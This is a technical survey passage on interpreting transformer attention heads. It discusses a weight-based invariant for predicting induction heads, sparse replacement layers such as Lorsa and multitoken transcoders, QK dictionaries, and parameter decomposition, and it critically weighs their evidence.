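Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in Llama-3.1 often implement the same relation, or that one promotes an answer the other suppresses. Sharing a value matrix makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it, because two heads with unrelated output matrices could read the same information about a country and promote different tokens. The similarity must therefore come partly from training.

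### Predicting induction heads

Instead of choosing one distance, Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with distance:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\| W_{QK}(\delta) - W_{QK}(0) \|_F^2}{\| W_{QK}(0) \|_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

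with distances up to the model's context length. They double each time because RoPE's rotation speeds are also spaced by a constant factor. The rotations and rescalings of planes that RoPE still permits don't change $W_{QK}(\delta)$ at any distance, so $\rho$ passes the invariance test for them.

If the head's query columns are perpendicular and the two in each plane have equal length, turning a plane by an angle $\theta$ changes its part of the QK matrix by $4\sin^2(\theta/2)$ times that part's energy. In the $d = 4$ example, the ratio inside the sum is 2 at a quarter turn and 4 at a half turn. So $\rho$ depends mostly on how a head divides its weight between fast and slow planes. With the usual speeds, a head width of 64 and a context of 2,048 tokens, $\rho$ is about 1 for random weights. It would be about 0.4 for a head that used only the slower half of its planes and about 1.5 for one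 that used only the faster half.

An induction head has to recognise a matching token at any distance, which fast rotation would disrupt, so it should have a low $\rho$. To test this, Bento ran four models on repeated random sequences, gave each head an induction score, and compared the ranking by score with the ranking by $\rho$.

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads all within |
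|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The sign is the same in all four models, and the correlations are too strong to be accidental. But $\rho$ is imprecise at detecting individual heads. One would have to examine about 49 of TinyLlama's 704 heads, and about 307 of Mistral-7B's 1,024, to be sure of including the top ten.

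Bento concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is clearly not sufficient, since induction also needs a suitable OV matrix and an earlier head that supplies information about the previous token. But the data don't show that it is necessary. A correlation of −0.55 leaves room for exceptions, and a cut-off that has to include 30% of the heads is a weak requirement.

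Depth could also explain part of the correlation. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, so they can't occur in the first layer, and $\rho$ may vary with depth for unrelated reasons. Comparing heads within each layer would control for depth, but Bento reports only correlations across whole models. In TinyLlama and Mistral, which use GQA, heads in the same group share their keys, so they aren't independent data points.

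Bento proves that if $\rho$ is zero, a head's scores don't depend on distance at any of the sampled offsets. But no full-rank head has a $\rho$ of zero, because every plane turns at least slightly from one token to the next. For real heads, a low $\rho$ means the positional part is small on average over all directions of the residual stream, but it could still be large in the directions that the inputs use most.

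$\rho$ also fails the test for one freedom, as Bento acknowledges. Adding the same constant to all of a token's scores doesn't affect its attention, but it can change the QK matrix and therefore $\rho$. Bento expects weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to keep such useless components small. RoPE also helps, because its rotation makes the shift vary with position. But the shift stays closest to constant in the slowest planes, which are the ones that give a head a low $\rho$. Some heads could therefore have a low $\rho$ because of weights that hardly affect where they attend.

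Induction is the only specialisation the paper tests, despite its title. Previous-token heads would be an obvious next case. They should have a high $\rho$ because they need to distinguish neighbouring positions, but $\rho$ couldn't tell them apart from heads that attend to some other nearby position. Rotating a head's queries within each plane changes the distance at which its scores peak, but it doesn't change $\rho$ if the query columns meet the condition above.

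Bento also used $\rho$ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that changes RoPE's rotation speeds so that a model can handle longer texts. Applying YaRN to all heads of Mistral-7B raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 7.63 to 19.37 on texts of 512 tokens, and from 5.44 to 162.96 on texts of 4,096. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ gave 12.92 and 130.34. Changing only half the heads would probably do less damage whichever half was chosen, and Bento does not report results for a random half.

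## Components of attention learned from activations, compared with heads

Researchers who interpret a head from its weights assume that the head is a meaningful unit. Some instead train a second model to imitate an attention layer, with a penalty that keeps most of the second model's parts inactive on any given text. The parts that activate are candidates for the layer's working units, and researchers can check whether they match the heads.

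### Attention superposition

Most of this work responds to a hypothesis called attention superposition, which holds that one head can perform several unrelated functions and that several heads can jointly perform one. Suppose head 1 divides its attention equally between the last name and the last comma in a text, and head 2 divides its attention equally between the same comma and the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If head 2 writes the negative of what head 1 writes, the contributions from the comma cancel, and the two heads together copy names although neither attends only to names.

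This unit is one term $u \circ c \circ g$ of the OV tensor, where $c$ is the direction it reads, $g$ is the direction it writes, and $u = (1, -1)^\top$ is the head vector. The exact CP form built from the layer's weights splits this unit into two terms, one for each head.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence for the hypothesis. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also complete acronyms and copy tokens. One attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. Sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers find features to which several heads contribute. Anthropic researchers built a toy case in which two heads carry five units. This evidence doesn't establish how common superposition is, because a head that nobody can interpret may have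 a single unrecognised function, and several heads may contribute to a feature because they all do the same thing.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues' method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces a layer's few wide heads with thousands of narrow ones. For each token $i$, a Lorsa layer works as follows:

1. Each Lorsa head computes queries, keys and attention weights $a_{ij}$ in the ordinary way.
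2. Its value for an attended token is a single number, $v_j = x_j c$, so the weighted average $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$ is a single number too.
3. The layer keeps the $K$ largest values of $z_i$ among all its heads and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each remaining head adds $z_i\, g^\top$ to the output, where $g$ is its one output direction.

Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's. For Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 heads of width 64 per layer, He and colleagues used about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B they used about 32,000, with 128 active. The Lorsa layers have eight times as many parameters as a standard attention layer of the same width.

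The heads are not fully independent. In Pythia, each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares one query matrix and one key matrix, which leaves 96 different QK matrices. Apart from step 3, such a group is an ordinary head with

$$W_{OV}^b = \sum_{\ell=1}^{64} c_\ell^b\, g_\ell^{b\top},$$

so a Lorsa layer has the block-term form of standard attention, with 96 blocks instead of 12. Step 3 makes the difference. Mixing the value columns of a Lorsa group, which would be harmless in an ordinary head, changes which values of $z_i$ are largest, so sparsity singles out individual directions. But these directions belong to the replacement layer and the data that trained it, not to the original layer.

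He and colleagues could not make the units narrow on the QK side. With the number of parameters held constant, performance fell sharply when they reduced the query and key width below the original 64 or used fewer independent QK matrices than there were original heads. They suggest that some units need many dimensions to find the right token, as an induction head does when it must match any token in the vocabulary.

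Lorsa left about 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK matrices started from random values, and 11.2% when they started from the original heads' matrices. Freezing them at the original heads' values raised this to 12.4%. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK matrices don't contain. But the frozen version, which can use only the original heads' attention patterns, does just 1.1 points worse than the version started from random values, so most of the reconstruction needs no new patterns.

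**Interpretability.** To score a Lorsa head for interpretability, GPT-4o read eight texts on which the head was most active, described what they had in common, and used the description to predict the head's activity on other samples, half of them random. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features from the same layer, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15. Heads and features both scored lower in deeper layers.

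The Lorsa heads found in Pythia include narrower versions of several known heads, such as induction heads for last names, abbreviations and the word "you". In Llama, some Lorsa heads attend from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency. Others form a family of arithmetic heads. On the prompt "36+62=", one head responds when the first number is from 27 to 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads narrow down the second number in the same way.

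These units are not always simpler than heads. The Lorsa head that responds to a second number ending in 2 does so only for addition. For subtraction, it responds when the smaller of the two numbers ends in 2, and for multiplication, it responds when the second number is 2 or 12.

He and colleagues projected the output of each Lorsa head onto the outputs of the original heads and counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three. (The main text says that about 25% are spread over several heads, but the appendix breakdown adds up to half.) The Lorsa induction head for "you" draws about equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7, although 5.0 contributes over six times as much as 5.7 to induction overall.

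Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads that feed each other's queries or keys, but He and colleagues recovered the induction circuit in a two-layer model whose MLPs they also replaced with sparse parts. A version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* for ICLR 2026 adds "subtoken" induction heads, which match characters instead of whole tokens. The same group has since combined Lorsa with sparse MLP replacements for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace both kinds of unit through the model on their own prompts.

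### Attention replacement layers

Anthropic's interpretability team tried a more ambitious replacement. In Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*'s 2025 account, which they ask readers to treat as preliminary, the replacement is a layer with many heads whose QK and OV matrices can each have whatever rank training gives them. This is a block-term form in which the size of each block is not set in advance. To keep the heads simple, they add a penalty of the form

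$$\sum_h \left( \|W_{QK}^h\|_* \, \|W_{OV}^h\|_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It doesn't depend on the basis inside a head.

Two examples show why $\beta$ has to lie between $\tfrac12$ and 1. First, take two unrelated rules of the "keep … in mind" kind, each needing one QK direction and one OV direction with singular value 1. One head that holds both rules has a penalty of $(2 \times 2)^\beta = 4^\beta$, while two separate heads have a total penalty of 2, which is lower if $\beta > \tfrac12$. Second, take an induction head that matches on $N$ dimensions and copies $M$. Its penalty is $(NM)^\beta$. Splitting it into $M$ heads that each copy one dimension gives a total of $M N^\beta$, which is higher if $\beta < 1$, so the penalty favors keeping induction in one head.

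The team found some heads that implemented single rules and some that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. They blame their training setup more than the idea, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. They then turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem.

### Multitoken transcoders

The most successful of these experiments used multitoken transcoders, which learn what a layer moves but borrow its attention patterns. An encoder computes sparse feature activations $\phi_f(x_j)$ at each token, a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns moves each feature, and a decoder writes the result:

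$$y_i = \sum_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_{f,h}\, a_{ij}^h \Big)\, \phi_f(x_j)\, g_f^\top .$$

If each $\phi_f$ were linear, this would be a CP form of the OV tensor with learned head vectors $u_f$. The form therefore allows units like the one in the example with the name and the comma.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. As a control, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. The control usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This shows that features use several heads, but not necessarily that they are in superposition. If three heads do the same job, the single-head version needs three features where the full version needs one, even without superposition. Better evidence is that single-head features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more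 often, as one would expect if heads mix jobs that the full version can separate.

The head vectors also show where heads remain useful units. Induction features rely mainly on known induction heads. Features with similar head vectors form clusters and often have related functions, such as predicting delimiters or copying in code. The cluster sizes follow a smooth power law, so they show no sign of a division between heads' narrow, one-dimensional functions and their broad copying functions.

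Some units may span more than one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They consider this significant evidence for units that span layers. An explanation that assumes less is that both layers read much of the same information from the residual stream, and a joint description only has to include it once.

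They regard the question of why a model attends where it does as unsolved. Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given, so they can't answer it even in principle.

### Dictionaries for attention scores

To explain the patterns, Jermyn and colleagues tried "QK diagonalization". It gives each feature a query encoder $\phi_f$ and a key encoder $\psi_f$ and allows only matching pairs to interact. In the version that covers all the heads of a layer, the score is

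$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_f m_{hf}\, \phi_f(x_i)\, \psi_f(x_j).$$

With linear encoders, this is the CP form of collaborative attention. The added ingredient is again sparsity.

Jermyn and colleagues could not reproduce the attention patterns closely with few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all the contribution, whatever the total number of features. In the version with all heads, the remaining features tended to cancel, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The induction features included some for surnames and some for syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one features can't reproduce attention patterns at all, and have moved to features of higher rank, which are blocks instead of single CP terms. Lorsa's failure with narrow queries and keys supports this suspicion.

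An earlier project lets every query feature interact with every key feature. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes experiments on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, in two stages:

1. Two sparse networks read the residual stream, one to produce the queries of all 12 heads and the other to produce the keys. Each has 2,400 features. Training makes the resulting attention patterns match the original ones. Two extra losses combine new queries with original keys and the reverse, since the networks could otherwise settle on an arbitrary rotation of both.
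2. Multiplying the two networks' output weights gives an array $\mathcal{F}$ with one entry for each query feature, key feature and head. A second round of training finds a mask that sets as many entries as possible to zero without changing the patterns.

The score is then

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f,k} \mathcal{F}_{hfk}\, \phi_f(x_i)\, \psi_k(x_j),$$

apart from bias terms. This is a Tucker form with a sparse core and more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. The core of standard attention is sparse too, but each of its 768 nonzero entries belongs to a single pair of columns and a single head. Here one pair of features can affect many heads.

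The mask removed over 99.9% of the 69 million entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. This figure overstates the mask's effect, because 80% to 95% of the features never became active. Among the active features, it removed 80% to 90%. Only 144 to 270 query features and 256 to 524 key features were active per layer, which may mean that attention uses few features or that the training could be better. Many pairs were hard to interpret.

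The clearest result comes from two heads in layer 10. Head 10.0 copies names and head 10.7 suppresses them, but the same pair of features contributed most to both heads' attention to names. The two heads share this QK unit, and only their OV matrices explain why one raises a name's probability and the other lowers it. With a dictionary for the QK tensor alone, the heads would appear to do the same job. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that what a unit attends to and what it moves are coupled, since features trained without regard to attention usually did worse in their single-head transcoders.

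A simpler option is to take features from an existing sparse autoencoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that expanding both residual vectors into features turns an attention score into a sum over pairs of features, plus bias terms. The weights determine how strongly each pair interacts, and the text determines how active the two features are. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses these interactions to explain attention patterns within traced circuits. This approach keeps the heads as units and explains what each one responds to.

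### Features that a researcher chooses

Data can also divide the QK matrix of a single head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person has chosen. For each query $q$, they find a key $k^+$ that matches it in this property and a key $k^-$ that does not, with everything else held equal. They then compute

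$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k^+\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k^-\big],$$

a $d_h \times d_h$ matrix in which the effects of all other properties cancel. Its leading singular vectors give the subspaces that carry the property in the queries and the keys.

One test used a single trained head that had to find a token by two hidden properties. When the properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each. Swapping the coordinates for both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the number of dimensions for each.

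In tensor terms, the method splits one head's block into smaller low-rank blocks. These all have the same head vector, so the QK tensor can't determine them, and the contrast between keys supplies the missing information. Lee and colleagues count the singular values that hold 99% of the energy, and this count can depend on the basis inside the head, although the exact rank of $\Delta C$ doesn't.

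The researchers also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B and found subspaces for categories such as the type of item in a list. But the toy head shows the limit of choosing features by hand. Even with spare capacity, the head split each property into independent coordinates that the researchers had not looked for, so the method found the right subspace without identifying the units the head used within it.

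### Decomposing the weights with causal tests

Parameter decomposition uses data to split the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, which can outnumber its rank. A separate network predicts which parts are necessary for each input. Training requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that few are necessary at a time, and that removing the others in random combinations leaves the output unchanged. Singular value decomposition also gives rank-one parts, but the new method adds a causal test of whether the model can work without them.

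*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the method to a two-layer model with one head per layer. A special token appeared twice in the input, and the model had to output the token that had followed it the first time. The decomposition found the expected induction circuit, with one part each for the queries and keys of both layers and for the values of the first. The second layer's values needed 11 parts, presumably because they had to encode which of 128 tokens to copy. A single QK part was enough because the model only had to recognise one special token, so this result does not contradict the evidence that QK units are wide.

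The experiment on GPT-2 small provides little evidence about attention, because it decomposed the model on two sentences about athletes, and the parts whose removal affected the answers were in the first MLP layer.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a whole language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of width 128. It uses random combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts and also searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. In the second layer, the query weights have 15 parts that are ever needed and the key weights have 48.

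Each part covers all the heads. Write the wide query matrix as $\sum_c v_c w_c^\top$ and the wide key matrix as $\sum_{c'} r_{c'} t_{c'}^\top$, and let $w_c^h$ and $t_{c'}^h$ be the sections that belong to head $h$. Then

$$W_{QK}^h(\delta) = \sum_{c,c'} v_c \left( w_c^{h\top}\, \Theta_\delta\, t_{c'}^h \right) r_{c'}^\top ,$$

where $\Theta_\delta$ is the RoPE rotation. At each offset this is a Tucker form whose core has $6 \times 15 \times 48 = 4{,}320$ entries if we keep only the parts in use. The full query and key modes could have rank 768. Keeping only the parts that each input needs does cost accuracy, however. It raises the whole model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

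Three behaviours in this layer relate to heads in different ways:

- One query part and one key part, both necessary on more than 96% of tokens, direct attention to recent tokens. The effect is strongest in head 1. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, and removing any other query part had no visible effect.
- The same query part interacts with a key part for punctuation and line breaks. This makes most heads look back to the last such boundary, each over its own range of distances.
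- A query part for verbs such as "is" interacts with one key part for "it" and another for "there" and "here". These interactions are mostly in head 3, with a smaller share in head 5, so this unit comes close to matching a head.

The removal experiment is good evidence that several heads depend on one direction of the residual stream. It is less certain that they form a single unit, because each head has its own section $w_c^h$. The training objective counts a part that covers six heads once, but it counts six single-head parts six times even if they all read the same direction, so it favours merging whenever the heads need that direction on the same tokens. A query part that is almost always necessary may also work much like a shared query bias. On the OV side, the heads that attend to recent tokens read from subspaces that overlap no more than random ones would, so they seem to carry different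 information from those tokens.

### Forms and units compared

| Method | Tensor form | What selects the units | Relation to heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorsa | block-term, more blocks than heads, OV blocks divided into columns | sparsity on text | about half come mainly from one head |
| Attention replacement layer | block-term, free block sizes | nuclear-norm penalty | messy, with some clear induction heads |
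| Multitoken transcoder | CP form of the OV tensor, learned head vectors | sparsity on text | many features combine heads |
| QK diagonalization | CP form of the QK tensor | sparsity on text | depends on the version, one head or all |
| Bilinear QK dictionary | Tucker, sparse core | sparsity and a trained mask | one pair can serve several heads |
| Contrastive covariance | smaller blocks inside one head | a researcher's choice of property | always within a head |
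| Parameter decomposition | Tucker, dense core | removal tests | most parts span several heads |

### Do different runs find the same units?

Learned units have no uniqueness guarantee like the one for exact block terms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests whether a second run finds similar parts by decomposing the same model from a different random start and finding the closest match for each part. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training, and it was 0.28 for whole rank-one parts. These averages cover the MLPs as well as attention. Sparse replacements for MLP layers reached 0.81 when trained to reproduce each layer separately, but 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as the parameter decomposition was.

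The parts are far from random, but many of them differ between runs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, it would be too strong to speak of "the" components of a layer, even if each decomposition were accurate. The number of parts in use across the whole model is more stable, staying between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold.

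The removal tests also have limits, because some parts that the method marks as unnecessary can still ruin the output when removed together. Removing a harmful combination found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original, but a 320-step search raised the divergence to 40.

Lorsa reached similar errors from random and original starting weights, so both runs fit the layer about equally well, but they may have found different heads. A head can also behave quite differently on a broad sample of text than on a specific dataset, according to a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads. A unit that seems to do one job on the training text may therefore do several on other text.
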